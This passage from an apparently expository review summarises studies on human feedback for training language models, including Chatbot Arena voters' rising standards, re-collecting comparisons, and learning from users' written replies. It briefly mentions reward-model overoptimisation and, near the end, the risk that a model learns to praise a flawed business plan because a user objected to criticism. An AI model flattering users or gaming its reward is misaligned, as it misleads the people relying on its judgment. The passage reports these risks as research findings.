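Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, directly tested whether people's standards change. They analysed 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one reply, a tie or "both are bad". All the analysed votes were on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad".

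| Measure, for the same pair of models | Change per month, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| "Both are bad", all votes | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", 2024 only | +1.91 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", same voter judging the same pair again | +2.30 |
| "Both are bad", first recorded votes, by the voter's arrival date | +1.25 |
| Stronger model wins, when voters pick a winner, 2024 only | 0.00 |

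People rejected both replies more often, but their preference for the stronger model held steady in 2024. Chen and colleagues also tested whether people judge more harshly just after seeing a good reply. The website chooses which models appear, so voters didn't control the quality of the replies in their previous comparison. Seeing a stronger model in that comparison did not make their next verdict harsher. Standards seem to have risen gradually over months.

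Harder questions could also produce this trend. The trend persisted on easy English prompts (+1.30), but the records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out every change in what people asked. They also identified voters by network address, and an address doesn't always correspond to one person.

The voters didn't know which models they were judging, so they can't have compared a reply with that model's usual behaviour. Their standards probably depended on what AI in general could do. A test closer to the dog experiment would show everyone the same reply after showing some of them better replies from the assistant and others worse ones. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

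The results suggest that, as training data, a thumbs-down from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, while the meaning of a choice between two replies changes less over time. Ji and Chen relied on the same difference when they compared only clips from the same five seconds. Individual choices can still be unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

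Scores for single items can also shift within a session. In an experiment from *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), which didn't involve chat assistants, 240 workers scored five items in every possible order. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the best got somewhat higher ones, apparently because workers had learned what range to expect.

### Fresh comparisons

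One remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect new comparisons of the current language model's replies. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this, using a larger reward model in place of the human rater on 1,000 prompts per round. The learner's reward model agreed better with the simulated rater after each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Results were best when they kept all the old comparisons and restarted the language model from its original version each round. A language model that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when training continued from it.

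Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices. Their best version generated sixteen replies to each prompt and requested a choice between the two for which the predictions of 100 variants of the reward model differed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a model trained on 200,000 choices between the original model's replies. They also project, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

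Their method adds a small positive constant to every learning signal. Without it, performance eventually collapsed. A constant surplus of praise kept Knox and Stone's robots from reaching the water and ending their task, but it can't delay the end of a task that lasts for one reply.

Both studies used a fixed program as the rater, so old comparisons stayed valid. Keeping all of them might work less well with human raters whose standards change.

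### Learning from what users write

Users can explain what was wrong with a response in a written correction, but not with a thumbs-down. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while in only 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction. Trainers of simple agents generally praised more than they criticised, but they knew they were teaching. A satisfied ChatGPT user can move on without comment, which leaves the meaning of silence uncertain, the same problem that SABL tries to resolve.

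Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply using the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a study with ten people, judges preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

The corrections account for only part of the improvement. In an automated test against ChatGPT's original replies, the untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the user's comment raised this to 46.3%, and including the comment raised it to 52.0%. Most of the gain disappeared without a conventional reward model to discard bad rewrites.

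For mathematics, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding assistants. A language model reads each developer's reply as an evaluation of the assistant's previous work and marks unclear reactions as neutral.

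Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the written reaction without turning it into a rating or a rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier reply:

advantage of a token = log(probability with the message / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the probability of continuing after "yes" falls from 60% to 6% when the model is given the objection, the advantage is about −2.3, and training makes the explanation less likely. If the model already tends to stop after "yes", a reminder to be brief barely changes that probability, so the signal fades, as it does in COACH. Here a program calculates the advantage, so people don't have to give feedback in that form.

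Training Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations selected for useful feedback raised its scores modestly, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of reply quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and lowered the score for difficult mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0% to 13.4%. In a separate test with simulated users, the model adapted when a user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges.

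When the user's next message was unrelated to the reply, the advantages were close to zero. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may also send relevant messages that encourage misleading or unsafe replies, and that their method can't by itself tell good guidance from bad. For example, if a user objects to fair criticism of a business plan, the model could learn to praise the plan.
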